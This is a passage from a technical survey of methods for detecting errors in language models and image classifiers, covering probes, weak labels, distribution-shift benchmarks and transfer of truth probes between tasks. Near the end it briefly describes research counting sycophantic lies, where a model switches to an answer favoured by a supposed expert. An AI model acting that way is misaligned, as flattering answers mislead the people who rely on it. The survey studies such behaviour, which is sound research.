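The later layers process the altered hidden states, which leads to a new hidden state at the end of the answer. This final state, scaled to length 1, is r. The detector compares r with two reference directions, μ_true and μ_false, and computes

P(true | r) = e^(κ μ_true · r) / (e^(κ μ_true · r) + e^(κ μ_false · r))

In the experiments, λ is 5 and κ is 10. The language model's weights never change, so removing v restores the original model. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, v has 4,096 numbers, far more than the number of labels used to fit it.

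Park and colleagues first fit v to a set of labelled answers, 32 for TruthfulQA and 64 for each of three other datasets. They then guess labels for the unlabelled answers, matching the proportion of false answers in the labelled set. They keep the 128 most confident guesses and continue training on these and the true labels.

The table gives the AUROCs for LLaMA-3.1-8B and the approximate number of labels used to train the fully supervised version. TriviaQA and NQ Open contain general-knowledge questions, and SciQ contains science questions.

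| Dataset | Labelled answers only | With guessed labels added | All answers labelled | Labels: few / all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.809 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 32 / 510 |
| TriviaQA | 0.808 | 0.840 | 0.872 | 64 / 7,400 |
| SciQ | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.886 | 64 / 650 |
| NQ Open | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.780 | 64 / 2,600 |

Training on the small labelled set alone came within 0.07 of full supervision on every dataset, and adding guessed labels closed at least about half of the remaining gap. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method stayed within 0.03 of full supervision on three datasets but fell 0.044 short on TriviaQA. Park and colleagues also varied the number of labels between 8 and 64. Sets of 32 and 64 came close to full supervision, but 8 labels were too few.

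These counts again leave out 100 labelled answers that Park and colleagues used to choose the layer and other settings. With those included, the totals are 132 labels on TruthfulQA and 164 on the other datasets. Someone with only 32 labelled answers would have to take the settings from another dataset, and might get a worse result.

Park and colleagues argue that the vector v is essential, because the same training without it gave an AUROC of only 0.522 on TruthfulQA. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two reference directions start at random and move by about 1% at each update, so they would still be mostly random after the 20 updates of the first stage. Only v lets training move the hidden states towards them. Ordinary hidden states do contain information about errors, since a standard classifier trained on them with all the labels scored 0.782 in the same experiments.

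The method also uses the labelled set to estimate what share of answers to treat as false. With only 32 labels, that estimate has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. An unrepresentative labelled set made detection only slightly worse in tests by Park and colleagues. When they reversed the proportions of true and false answers in the set, the AUROC fell from 0.842 to 0.821 on TruthfulQA and from 0.858 to 0.827 on SciQ.

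### Training on a stand-in for correctness

Some detectors learn to predict another measure of reliability instead of error labels. Kossen and colleagues did this in 2024 with semantic entropy probes. Semantic entropy measures how much a language model's answers to the same question vary in meaning. If all ten answers to a question about Connecticut's capital mean "Hartford", the entropy is 0. If five mean "Hartford" and five mean "New Haven", it is log 2, or about 0.69. Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, so they train a linear probe to predict from the hidden states whether the entropy is high. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer. Nobody has to check whether answers are correct to create its training targets.

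Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats consistently. If the model wrongly answers "New Haven" all ten times, the entropy is 0 and the probe learns to treat the hidden states behind that answer as reliable. This weakness matters most for questions that lead a model to repeat a common misconception. In Du and colleagues' tests with LLaMA-2-7B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.622 on TruthfulQA and 0.732 on TriviaQA, and a probe that copied it perfectly would score the same.

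Another stand-in is the verdict of a second language model. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, had LLaMA-2-7B answer questions about short passages, some of which did not contain the answer. They then labelled each response in two ways:

- Automatic matching accepts a response that contains a reference answer word for word or has a similar enough meaning, measured by a similarity of at least 0.72 between sentence representations. If the passage does not answer the question, it accepts only responses that decline to answer.
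- A judge model, Mistral-7B, reads the passage, question and response and decides whether the passage supports the response.

The probes learn mainly from the judge's verdicts. Salehmohamed and colleagues trained five kinds of probe on 10,500 responses. The probes ranged from a small network that reads the average hidden state to transformers that compare layers and tokens. The transformers worked best. Each probe takes less than 7 milliseconds per response, while generating a response takes about 4.3 seconds.

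Both labelling methods can make systematic errors. Word matching would accept "not Hartford but New Haven" because it contains the reference answer, Hartford. The judge may misread a passage, and it assesses whether the passage supports the response, not whether the response is true. Salehmohamed and colleagues found that the two methods tend to disagree on paraphrases and partly supported answers, so the mistakes are probably concentrated on certain kinds of response. No person labelled the responses, so a high test score for a probe would show agreement with the judge, including on the judge's mistakes.

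MetaUE predicts a language model's reliability from the question alone, before the model has written anything. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, train a small network to predict a score called Logit Magnitude from features that a separate, frozen text encoder computes from the question. Logit Magnitude measures how large the positive logits are at each token of an answer and averages the highest values. Computing this score for training requires at least part of an answer, but no error labels. Zhu and colleagues describe MetaUE as competitive in several of their tests with methods that use the answer.

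MetaUE scores each question without using the base model's hidden states or its answer. If a model gives six right and four wrong answers to the same question, all ten get the same score. MetaUE can therefore identify questions that are likely to cause errors, but not which answers to a question are wrong. It also inherits Logit Magnitude's mistakes, because a wrong answer that Logit Magnitude rates as reliable becomes an example of reliability in MetaUE's training data.

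The harm from a stand-in's mistakes depends on whether they are random. Random mistakes, like the wrong labels in Chen and colleagues' experiment, keep the answers in the same order but make training less efficient. If a stand-in accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones at random, differences between answers shrink by half, and a detector needs roughly four times as many examples to find them.

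Park and colleagues measured this effect by reversing some of the correct guesses on TruthfulQA. With 5% of the guessed labels wrong, the AUROC was 0.842. It fell to 0.838 with 10% wrong, 0.822 with 20% and 0.813 with 25%. Training on the 32 true labels alone had given 0.809, so the guessed labels added almost nothing when a quarter of them were wrong.

Systematic mistakes are worse, because more data does not remove them. If a stand-in accepts every answer that repeats a popular misconception, the detector learns that mistake more reliably as the training set grows. A small set of answers checked by people could reveal the problem if it includes enough of these answers.

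The error labels in the other language-model experiments are themselves approximations. Du, Park, Sharma and their colleagues mainly labelled answers by automatically comparing them with reference answers. When Park and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the answers instead, their method's AUROC on TruthfulQA fell from 0.842 to 0.751 for LLaMA-3.1-8B but barely changed for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.873 to 0.872. The choice of labelling rule can therefore matter more than whether there are 32 labels or 510.

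The table lists the labels and substitutes for labels that each method used in these experiments. "Error labels" includes those made by automatically comparing the network's answer with a reference answer.

| Method | Labels of correct answers or errors | Cheaper substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet meta-model, 10% run | About 5,000 class labels | None |
| LOTUS, 5% run | Error labels for at most about 300 answers on TruthfulQA or 165 on TyDiQA-GP | Unlabelled hidden states, for compression |
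| HaloScope | 100 error labels, all for tuning | Guessed labels for unlabelled answers, about 510 on TruthfulQA |
| Steering vector | 32 or 64 error labels for fitting and 100 for tuning | Guessed labels for 128 answers |
| Semantic entropy probes | None for the training target | Variation in meaning among sampled answers |
| Weakly supervised probes | No human error labels, but reference answers for automatic matching | A judge model's verdicts on a set of 10,500 responses |
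| MetaUE | None for the training target | Logit Magnitude scores |

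## Tests of image classifiers under distribution shift

Most of the image experiments above used test images from the same source as the training data, or images of classes that the classifier had never learned. In 2022, Jaeger and colleagues published a benchmark called FD-Shifts that also covers images that differ from the training data but still belong to one of the classifier's classes. No detector they tested beat maximum softmax probability (MSP) across all these types of test images.

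### The FD-Shifts benchmark

FD-Shifts uses six collections of images. Jaeger and colleagues applied 15 corruptions, each at five levels of severity, to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For changes of source, they used CAMELYON (microscope images of tissue from several hospitals) and iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras in different places). For new subclasses, they used BREEDS, which groups ImageNet pictures into 13 broad classes, and tested the classifier on varieties missing from its training data. They also trained a classifier on the broad classes of CIFAR-100 with one variety of each left out. For new classes, they tested a classifier on images from a different collection or held back 40% of the classes during training.

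The benchmark used small convolutional networks to test most methods, including MSP, other scores computed from the output, ConfidNet, and two methods that train the classifier to give a confidence score along with its answer. It used a fine-tuned vision transformer (ViT) to test Mahalanobis distance, at that time a leading method for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Although the benchmark covers a broad range of shifts, only two of its methods, ConfidNet and Mahalanobis distance, read the hidden layers of a trained classifier.

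The table gives the AURC of both methods next to that of MSP on the same type of network. Lower is better.

| Test images | MSP, convolutional | ConfidNet, convolutional | MSP, ViT | Mahalanobis, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, unaltered | 0.070 | 0.073 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 0.289 | 0.290 | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100, new subclasses | 0.230 | 0.232 | 0.070 | 0.158 |
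| BREEDS, new subclasses | 0.175 | 0.176 | 0.105 | 0.159 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 0.070 | 0.144 | 0.071 | 0.170 |
| CAMELYON, new hospital | 0.143 | 0.132 | 0.063 | 0.095 |
| SVHN, unseen digits | 0.132 | 0.132 | 0.147 | 0.124 |

Mahalanobis distance did worse than MSP on every test where the classifier could have given a right answer, and its AURC was more than twice as high on the new CIFAR-100 subclasses and the new wildlife cameras. It did better on several tests with new classes, such as the unseen digits. ConfidNet was close to MSP on most tests and much worse on iWildCam. It beat MSP on CAMELYON, although results there varied so much that Jaeger and colleagues averaged ten training runs.

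The strongest baseline on many tests was Monte Carlo dropout, a variant of MSP that runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than this variant, but the dropout networks made fewer errors, so their AURC was lower, at 0.067 against 0.073 on unaltered CIFAR-100 images. Someone who wants fewer undetected errors would choose dropout here, provided they can run the network 50 times per image.

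### Why OOD detection looked like error prediction

Jaeger and colleagues point out that many papers on OOD detection said their purpose was to catch a classifier's errors, but tested only whether a method could tell new images from familiar ones. Papers on error prediction mostly used unaltered test images. Neither group tested methods on blurred images or images from new hospitals, which might cause many errors in practice.

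The OOD test can be misleading. Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 familiar images, of which it gets 100 wrong, and 1,000 images of new classes. A detector gives every familiar image a higher confidence score than every new one, but orders the familiar images at random. Its AUROC is 1 for OOD detection but 0.5, no better than guessing, for errors on the familiar images. Pooling all the images and scoring the detector on errors would still give an AUROC of (1,000 + 50)/1,100, or about 0.95, because 1,000 of the 1,100 errors are on new classes.

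The usual OOD test also penalizes good error detectors. It counts every familiar image as one the detector should accept, so a detector loses points for flagging a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong. Jaeger and colleagues therefore exclude the classifier's errors on familiar images from their tests on new classes and measure them separately. With blur or noise, the OOD label is arbitrary because someone has to decide how much makes an image an outlier, whereas the classifier's prediction is either right or wrong.

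Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found the same split between the two tasks with a larger set of methods. They compared 20 scoring methods on a convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned ViT, using four training datasets and three training methods. They sorted the sets of unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the training data in the features of CLIP, a separate vision-language model. They ranked the scoring methods on each test and looked for groups that were statistically tied for best.

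For errors on familiar images, scores computed from the output probabilities, including MSP, made up most of the top groups on both networks. For unfamiliar images in the middle and far groups, methods that use the hidden features did best on the convolutional network. One of these, fDBD, estimates how far an image's features lie from the boundaries where the classifier would change its answer. On the ViT, the most consistent methods were a score based on gradients and one that measures how poorly the main patterns of variation in the training features reproduce a new image's features.

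Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate the difference between the networks to how tightly each class's features cluster. In the convolutional network trained on 200 classes, features lay close to their class averages, and unfamiliar images tended to fall between these clusters. This complicates the argument that feature collapse, or tight clustering, hides unfamiliar inputs. Collapse may help a detector if new images land between clusters and harm it if they land inside one. The comparison covers only two types of network, which also differed in their pretraining, so it can't show that clustering caused the difference.

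In this study, the authors took all the unfamiliar images from datasets that they treated as having new classes, so the results do not show which score best predicts errors on corrupted images or images from a new source. They also summarize two medical benchmarks that fit the same pattern. In 2023, Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger tested error prediction on four sets of medical images with corruptions, new sources and unseen forms of disease, and no advanced method consistently beat MSP. In 2025, Gutbrod and colleagues tested OOD detection on 14 medical datasets, and methods that use the features usually beat methods based on probabilities.

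### CANARY: adding a distance to MSP

If MSP is better at predicting ordinary errors and the hidden features are better at recognizing unfamiliar images, a detector could combine them. Shin and Kim designed CANARY to add only what MSP lacks. It works on the penultimate features φ(x) of a frozen classifier:

1. Take the features of all training images that the classifier got right. Compute their average μ, and use principal component analysis to find the 512 directions in which they vary most.
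2. For a new image, subtract μ and remove those 512 directions. What remains is called the residual. If the columns of V are the 512 directions, the residual is r(x) = (I − VVᵀ)(φ(x) − μ).
3. Find the distance from r(x) to the 100th nearest residual among the stored training images of the predicted class.
4. Convert this distance to a percentile, s_r, which is the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert MSP in the same way to s_m, the share with a lower MSP.
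5. Combine the two percentiles with one weight w between 0 and 1:

S(x) = w ln s_m(x) + (1 − w) ln s_r(x)

A high S means the answer is probably right. Shin and Kim choose w on unaltered validation images by maximizing AUROC on half of them and checking the result on the other half. They average the outcome over five random splits and keep w fixed for all shifted images.

The weight w determines how easily an unusual residual can outweigh a higher MSP. Suppose answer A has s_m = 0.5 and s_r = 0.5, while answer B has a higher MSP but a very unusual residual, with s_m = 0.6 and s_r = 0.05. A's score is −0.69 for any weight. With w = 0.95, the value chosen for ViT-B/16, B scores −0.64 and ranks above A. With w = 0.8, the value for two of the other classifiers, B scores −1.01 and ranks below A.

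#### Why most distances repeat MSP

Shin and Kim varied the parts of the distance separately to see which ones add to MSP. On ViT-B/16, comparing an image with its predicted class instead of with all classes raised the AUROC of the distance alone by 5.6 percentage points. When they combined the distance with MSP, the advantage of using the predicted class shrank to about 0.2 points on every classifier. They conclude that distances that reflect how well the classes are separated mostly repeat what MSP measures. For example, an image halfway between dogs and cats is far from the typical dog, and its MSP is also low, so the distance adds little.

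Shin and Kim remove the 512 main directions to discard this repeated information, but their tests suggest that the step hardly matters. When they varied the share of directions removed from none to 90%, the AUROC of the combined score changed by at most 0.0021. They explain that the combination with MSP already makes the repeated information harmless. If so, skipping the principal component analysis would lose almost nothing except the savings in storage and computation.

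Comparing an image with its predicted class matters more under natural shifts. On ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, the class-specific distance improved on MSP for every classifier, while a distance to all classes made the result worse for ViT-B/16. Some of the signal may come from differences between classes rather than between images. Classes with more spread-out residuals also had higher error rates, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.64. Because CANARY uses one percentile scale for all classes, it tends to give lower scores to every answer in a spread-out class.

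#### Results

The main experiment tested five ImageNet classifiers under 77 conditions each: 75 combinations of corruption and severity, plus ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions. CANARY matched or beat MSP on excess AURC in 382 of the 385 cases. It did so on AUROC in 379, and the largest drop was 0.0002. The average gains were small.

| Classifier | MSP, unaltered images | Weight on MSP | MSP, shifted images | CANARY, shifted images |
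|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 |
| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 |

All the scores in the table are AUROCs. The gain grows from 0.0008 to 0.0088 as MSP gets worse on unaltered images, so a user could estimate the benefit before the data shifts. Of two fine-tuned versions of ViT-B/16, the one with the better MSP gained 0.0008, and the other, whose MSP scored 0.8651 on unaltered images, gained 0.0042. Shin and Kim found this trend in nine ImageNet networks and have not proved that it holds more widely.

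The count of 382 out of 385 is less impressive because the score puts 95% of its weight on MSP, so it cannot easily do much worse than MSP. Also, 375 of the cases are artificial corruptions, where MSP is already hard to beat. The safeguard still has some value, judging by the results of other detectors. Trust Score on its own matched or beat the AUROC of MSP in only 17 of the 385 cases, and an earlier combination of MSP with a residual that ignores the predicted class fell as much as 0.039 below MSP.

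Distances used alone were especially unreliable. On ViT-B/16, the distance to the nearest training examples in the full feature space had an average AUROC of 0.494, slightly worse than guessing. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.423 on the same classifier but 0.807 on ConvNeXt-B. CANARY's distance, tested without MSP, scored 0.747 on ViT-B/16, much better than the other two but still far below MSP.

The results on ImageNet-R are more favourable to hidden features. The table compares MSP with CANARY and with fDBD, which uses the penultimate features and the last layer's weights.

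| Classifier | MSP | CANARY | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.827 | 0.829 | 0.856 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.824 | 0.831 | 0.837 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.868 |
| Swin-B | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.853 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.851 |

On these images, fDBD alone beat MSP by 0.013 to 0.038, and it beat CANARY on every classifier. This fits the substantial grouping loss that Perez-Lebel and colleagues found on ImageNet-R. fDBD also beat MSP for four of the five classifiers on ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions and settings. But on noisy images with ViT-B/16, it scored 0.814, compared with 0.858 for MSP. Choosing between fDBD and MSP would therefore require knowing which kind of shift to expect, or having labelled examples of it. CANARY makes this choice unnecessary, but its gains on the renditions are smaller than fDBD's.

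On CIFAR-100, CANARY matched or beat MSP in 136 of 150 tests with corrupted images. With a ResNet-18, fDBD again had a higher average (0.801) than CANARY (0.796) or MSP (0.792).

#### Labels and blind spots

CANARY needs no labels from the shifted data, but Shin and Kim gave it the class labels of the full ImageNet training set and of 50,000 validation images. ViT-B/16 misclassifies 15.5% of the validation images, so each half of them contained about 3,900 errors for choosing a single weight. Far fewer would probably be enough. The distance is harder to compute with few labels, because it is measured to the 100th nearest example and so requires at least 100 correctly classified training images in every class. A user with 20 labelled images per class would have to replace 100 with a lower number, and Shin and Kim give no results for so small a set.

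Like other detectors that look for unusual features, CANARY fails to flag a cat whose features are typical of a dog. Shin and Kim acknowledge this and suggest adding a signal that doesn't come from these features, such as the distance to a class boundary or a measure computed from the raw image.

### Earlier layers under shift

In *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether earlier layers are more useful than the penultimate layer when the data shift. They froze a trained network, fitted a linear probe at each layer to predict the class, and compared the best earlier layer with the penultimate one.

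The largest gains came when the shift changed the mix of groups within a class. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the probes predict hair colour, which correlates with gender in the training data. Probes fitted only to the original training data had an accuracy on the worst-performing group of 56.0% at the penultimate layer and 82.0% at the best earlier layer. On Waterbirds, where birds appear against misleading backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 79.4% to 87.1%. Gains were much smaller for other shifts: 2 to 5 percentage points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 0.91 on ImageNet-A and 0.34 on ImageNet-R.

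These figures measure how often a new classifier is right, not how well the original classifier's errors can be predicted. But they imply that comparing layers could expose some errors. In the CelebA group where the penultimate probe was right 56% of the time, the earlier probe was right at least 82% of the time, so on at least 26% of the group's images the earlier probe was right and the penultimate probe was wrong. A detector that flagged disagreements between the two probes would catch all of these errors, which make up at least 59% of the penultimate probe's errors in the group. It might also raise many false alarms in groups where the penultimate probe was already accurate. Uselis and Oh did not test such a detector, and their results on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R suggest that any such gain would be small on those datasets.

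They suggest that earlier layers do better because shifts move their features less. For each group, they compared the average distance between test and training images with the average distance among training images. For rare groups, these distances differed more at the penultimate layer than at earlier ones. A stable layer helps classify shifted images, but a distance-based detector needs a layer that places them far from the training images. The best layer for correcting the classifier may therefore be a poor one for measuring unfamiliarity.

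Choosing the layer also takes labels. Uselis and Oh picked the best layer by its accuracy on labelled held-out images, which for CIFAR were half of the corrupted test set. They call the experiments above "zero-shot" because the probes learned only from the original data. Someone without labelled examples of the shift would have to guess which layer to use, and the best layer differed between datasets.

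### A separate network that predicts errors

An error predictor can also avoid the classifier's blind spots by not using its hidden layers. In *Unveiling AI's Blind Spots*, Han and Zhang (2025) trained a second network, the "mentor", to predict from an image whether the base classifier would classify it correctly. The mentor was pretrained on ImageNet. One part of it learns to reproduce the base classifier's logits, and another learns from error labels. During training, the emphasis shifts from the logits to the error labels.

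To obtain enough errors, Han and Zhang used adversarial images, which contain tiny changes calculated to make the classifier fail. Mentors that learned from these images did better on average than those that learned from unaltered or corrupted ones. Small changes worked best. On CIFAR-10, raising the largest allowed change to a pixel from 1/255 to 8/255 of its range reduced a mentor's average accuracy from 74.3% to 49.7%, about the level of guessing. Han and Zhang argue that slightly altered images lie close to the boundary between right and wrong answers, so a mentor can learn from them where that boundary is.

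The best version, SuperMentor, learned from one type of attack on ImageNet images. The table compares it with a rule that accepts answers with an MSP above 0.7. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on right answers and on wrong answers, so guessing gives 50%.

| Test images | MSP above 0.7 | SuperMentor |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.5% | 73.3% |
| Speckle noise | 71.6% | 69.2% |
| Blur | 70.7% | 65.6% |
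| Spatter | 73.9% | 71.1% |
| Altered colour saturation | 76.5% | 69.9% |
| CW attack | 70.0% | 67.4% |
| PGD attack | 50.3% | 73.1% |
| Jitter attack | 50.4% | 70.3% |
| PIFGSM attack (used in training) | 53.6% | 75.4% |
| Average | 65.1% | 70.4% |

SuperMentor has the higher average only because of three of the four attacks, against which the MSP rule was almost useless. On unaltered and corrupted images, MSP was better every time, by 2 to 7 points. Attacks make up four of the nine tests, and few applications would face them that often. But SuperMentor has a large advantage where someone is deliberately trying to fool the classifier.

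Han and Zhang also tested SuperMentor on shifts it had not seen in training. It was 62.2% accurate on ImageNet-R, 62.6% on sketches and about 70% on images with swapped backgrounds. They report no MSP results for these images. On microscope images of colorectal tissue, SuperMentor averaged 81.8%, compared with 76.5% for ConfidNet and 72.1% for the best of three MSP thresholds. The MSP average improved steadily as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, so a higher threshold might have narrowed the gap.

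ConfidNet and Trust Score, which read the classifier's hidden layers, did worse than the MSP rule on every unaltered or corrupted set of ImageNet images. Against the three attacks that defeated MSP, Trust Score reached 58% to 61%, so the hidden features still held some information about the classifier's errors, though SuperMentor, which reads the image itself, did better. SuperMentor was trained on adversarial errors and the other two methods were not, so these results don't fairly compare hidden features with images as sources of information. Training a probe on the classifier's hidden features with the same adversarial images would separate the effect of the features from the effect of the training data.

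SuperMentor saves little labelling, since Han and Zhang trained it on 70% of ImageNet's 50,000 labelled validation images. The attacks used to alter training images also require access to the base classifier's weights. But they turn each labelled image into a new training example near the classifier's decision boundary, which could help when natural errors are rare. For CIFAR-10, a mentor trained on 7,000 labelled images altered by one attack averaged 74.3%. Adding unaltered and noisy versions of the same images tripled the training set and raised the average to 77.5%.

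## Tests of whether language-model error detectors transfer between tasks

People use the same language model for trivia, arithmetic and exam questions, so a detector fitted to its errors on one task will soon meet another. It saves labels only if it still works there. Researchers usually test this in four steps:

1. Choose several datasets, and record the model's hidden states for labelled examples from each.
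2. Train one probe per dataset.
3. Test every probe on every dataset.
4. Compare each transferred probe with the in-domain probe, which learned from the dataset used for the test.

The same result could be reported as successful transfer or as a failure, depending on whether the probe is compared with guessing or with a probe trained on the target task. For example, a probe trained on trivia might have an AUROC of 0.65 on biology questions, while a probe trained on biology questions has 0.80. Guessing has an AUROC of 0.50, so the trivia probe is better than guessing but has only half of the biology probe's advantage over it.

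### Truth of statements and correctness of answers

The studies also train probes to detect different things. Some probes are trained to detect whether a statement is true, using statements that the researcher writes and the model reads, such as "The city of Paris is in France". Others are trained to detect whether the model's own answer is correct, which requires asking the model questions and checking its answers. Some experiments fall between these two, showing the model a question together with a right or wrong answer supplied by the researcher.

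Only probes trained on the model's own answers use error labels. Researchers can also use a probe trained on true and false statements to detect errors in the model's answers, but it may fail there even if it classifies statements perfectly. If the probe measures whether a statement agrees with what the model has learned, it will miss errors that the model repeats consistently, as semantic entropy does. False statements written by researchers can also be easy to spot ("Berlin is the capital of France"), whereas a model's own errors are answers that it rated as likely.

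Labelled statements are easier to obtain than error labels. A table of cities and countries yields thousands of them without anyone checking a model's output. The same statements can also be used for every model, whereas error labels apply only to the model that produced the answers.

### Probes that do not transfer

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models' own answers were correct, using a second language model to label them. The seven datasets covered general factual questions (TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA), questions about a passage (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and mathematical word problems (SVAMP and GSM8K). Probes transferred well among the three sets of factual questions, but lost much of their AUROC on most other combinations of training and test datasets.

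They then compared the probes themselves. A linear probe gives each feature a weight, and the list of weights w is a direction in feature space. The cosine similarity of two directions is

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · w_B) / (‖w_A‖ ‖w_B‖)

The cosine similarity between the directions learned for two tasks is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks but above 0.7 for the pair TriviaQA and NQ. Detectors tended to transfer better between tasks with more similar directions, with a correlation of 0.59. Azizian and colleagues also trained probes with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, less than 15% of the features with nonzero weights overlapped.

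These comparisons are weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. A cosine of 0.4 is far from a right angle in a space of 3,584 features, where two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The penalty also tends to keep only one of several features that carry the same information, so two probes could use that information without sharing a feature.

The experiments with mixtures of tasks are stronger evidence that error detectors transfer poorly. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than an in-domain probe, which was trained on the seventh itself. They then used labels from the seventh task to find the best weighted sum of the probes for the other six, but this also did worse than the in-domain probe. A more complex detector, with 16 small networks and a gate to choose among them, only matched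 a linear probe trained on the same six datasets. Training on all seven datasets brought performance close to that of the in-domain probes.

Thresholds for accepting answers also transferred badly. Azizian and colleagues wanted to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on a new task. With the default threshold, probes accepted 34% of them on average, but 69% or more in a fifth of cases. The most cautious correction reduced the average to 9%, but the probes then accepted only 24% of the right answers.

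Transfer also depends on the base model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared the accuracy of correctness probes with a baseline that always chooses the more common label. On other datasets, probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their margin over this baseline, while probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than the baseline on average.

A high value of the same feature can predict an error in one dataset and a correct answer in another. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) examined probes that predict a Gemma model's errors before it begins to answer. Features selected as stable regardless of sign often reversed direction between sources of medical questions, and only 10.7% kept the same direction in all of them.

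Transfer can still work between closely related tasks. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe on either GSM8K or OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, to predict whether the model would eventually answer correctly. In both cases, the probe beat every baseline when tested on the other dataset.

### Early layers and negated statements

The choice of layer can reverse a probe's scores. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using statements given to the model. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on such sentences from layer 4 onwards. On negated sentences, the same probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning nearly every true sentence scored lower than nearly every false one.

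A probe trained on early layers could fail on negations if those layers mainly encode whether the city and country belong together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" contain the same matching pair, but only the first is true. A probe trained on the same sentences in the middle layers also worked on negations. Poulis and colleagues compared a direction that reverses under negation with one that does not. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the other about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the direction unaffected by negation explained more.

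Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that transfer to negations also improves with the model's ability. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and counted any AUROC above 0.5 on the negated versions as a success. The probes succeeded on no topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The Llama-3.1-8B probes used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong, so probes on a later layer might have transferred better.

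Other transfer failures persist in later layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements about two cities ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille") had an AUROC of 0.57 on similar statements about five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city statements. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model can check two cities by comparing them directly but has to count for a longer list.

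Subject matter is a poor guide to whether a probe will transfer between tasks. A probe trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple, negated and joined statements about cities, but did much worse on arithmetic with two or three operations. These results suggest that a probe transfers when the model has computed whether the statement is true by the layer and token that the probe reads.

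The wording of the prompt also affects transfer. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, probes trained on the simple city statements pointed in almost unrelated directions to those trained without the question. Yet the question improved some transfers. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transferred only weakly to the city statements without an instruction to assess the statement, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 with one.

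### From simple statements to questions

Bao and colleagues also tested whether easily collected labels for simple statements can replace labels from the target task. They trained probes on plain and negated statements and tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. They supplied one right and one wrong answer to each question. These probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself.

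The transferred probe surprisingly beat the in-domain probes, perhaps because the in-domain probes were weak. Bao and colleagues used 50 questions from each of 57 subjects, so the 70% training share contained about 4,000 question-answer pairs. Each hidden layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features, so a linear probe had about as many weights as training examples and could easily overfit. The researchers also chose the layer for how well it separated simple true and false statements. The result shows that clear, simple examples can be better training data than varied, difficult ones, but the probes judged supplied answers, not the model's own errors.

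Bao and colleagues sampled 20 of the model's own responses to each TriviaQA question, and 55.3% of them were correct. A statement probe, which used no error labels, accepted 80.3% of the responses, and 64.1% of those were correct. These figures imply that it rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. This is useful, but more than a third of the accepted answers were wrong. They did not compare the probe with one trained on TriviaQA.

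### Kinds of truth and lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model contains some directions that separate true from false in many settings and others that work in only one. Most of their experiments give the model statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments. With Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the others.

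Two kinds of lying were exceptions. One was sycophantic lying in the model's answers to science and mathematics questions. Ying and colleagues asked each question twice, the second time with a note from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted a switch from the model's first answer to the expert's as a sycophantic lie. The results were similar when they kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, where every such lie is also an error.

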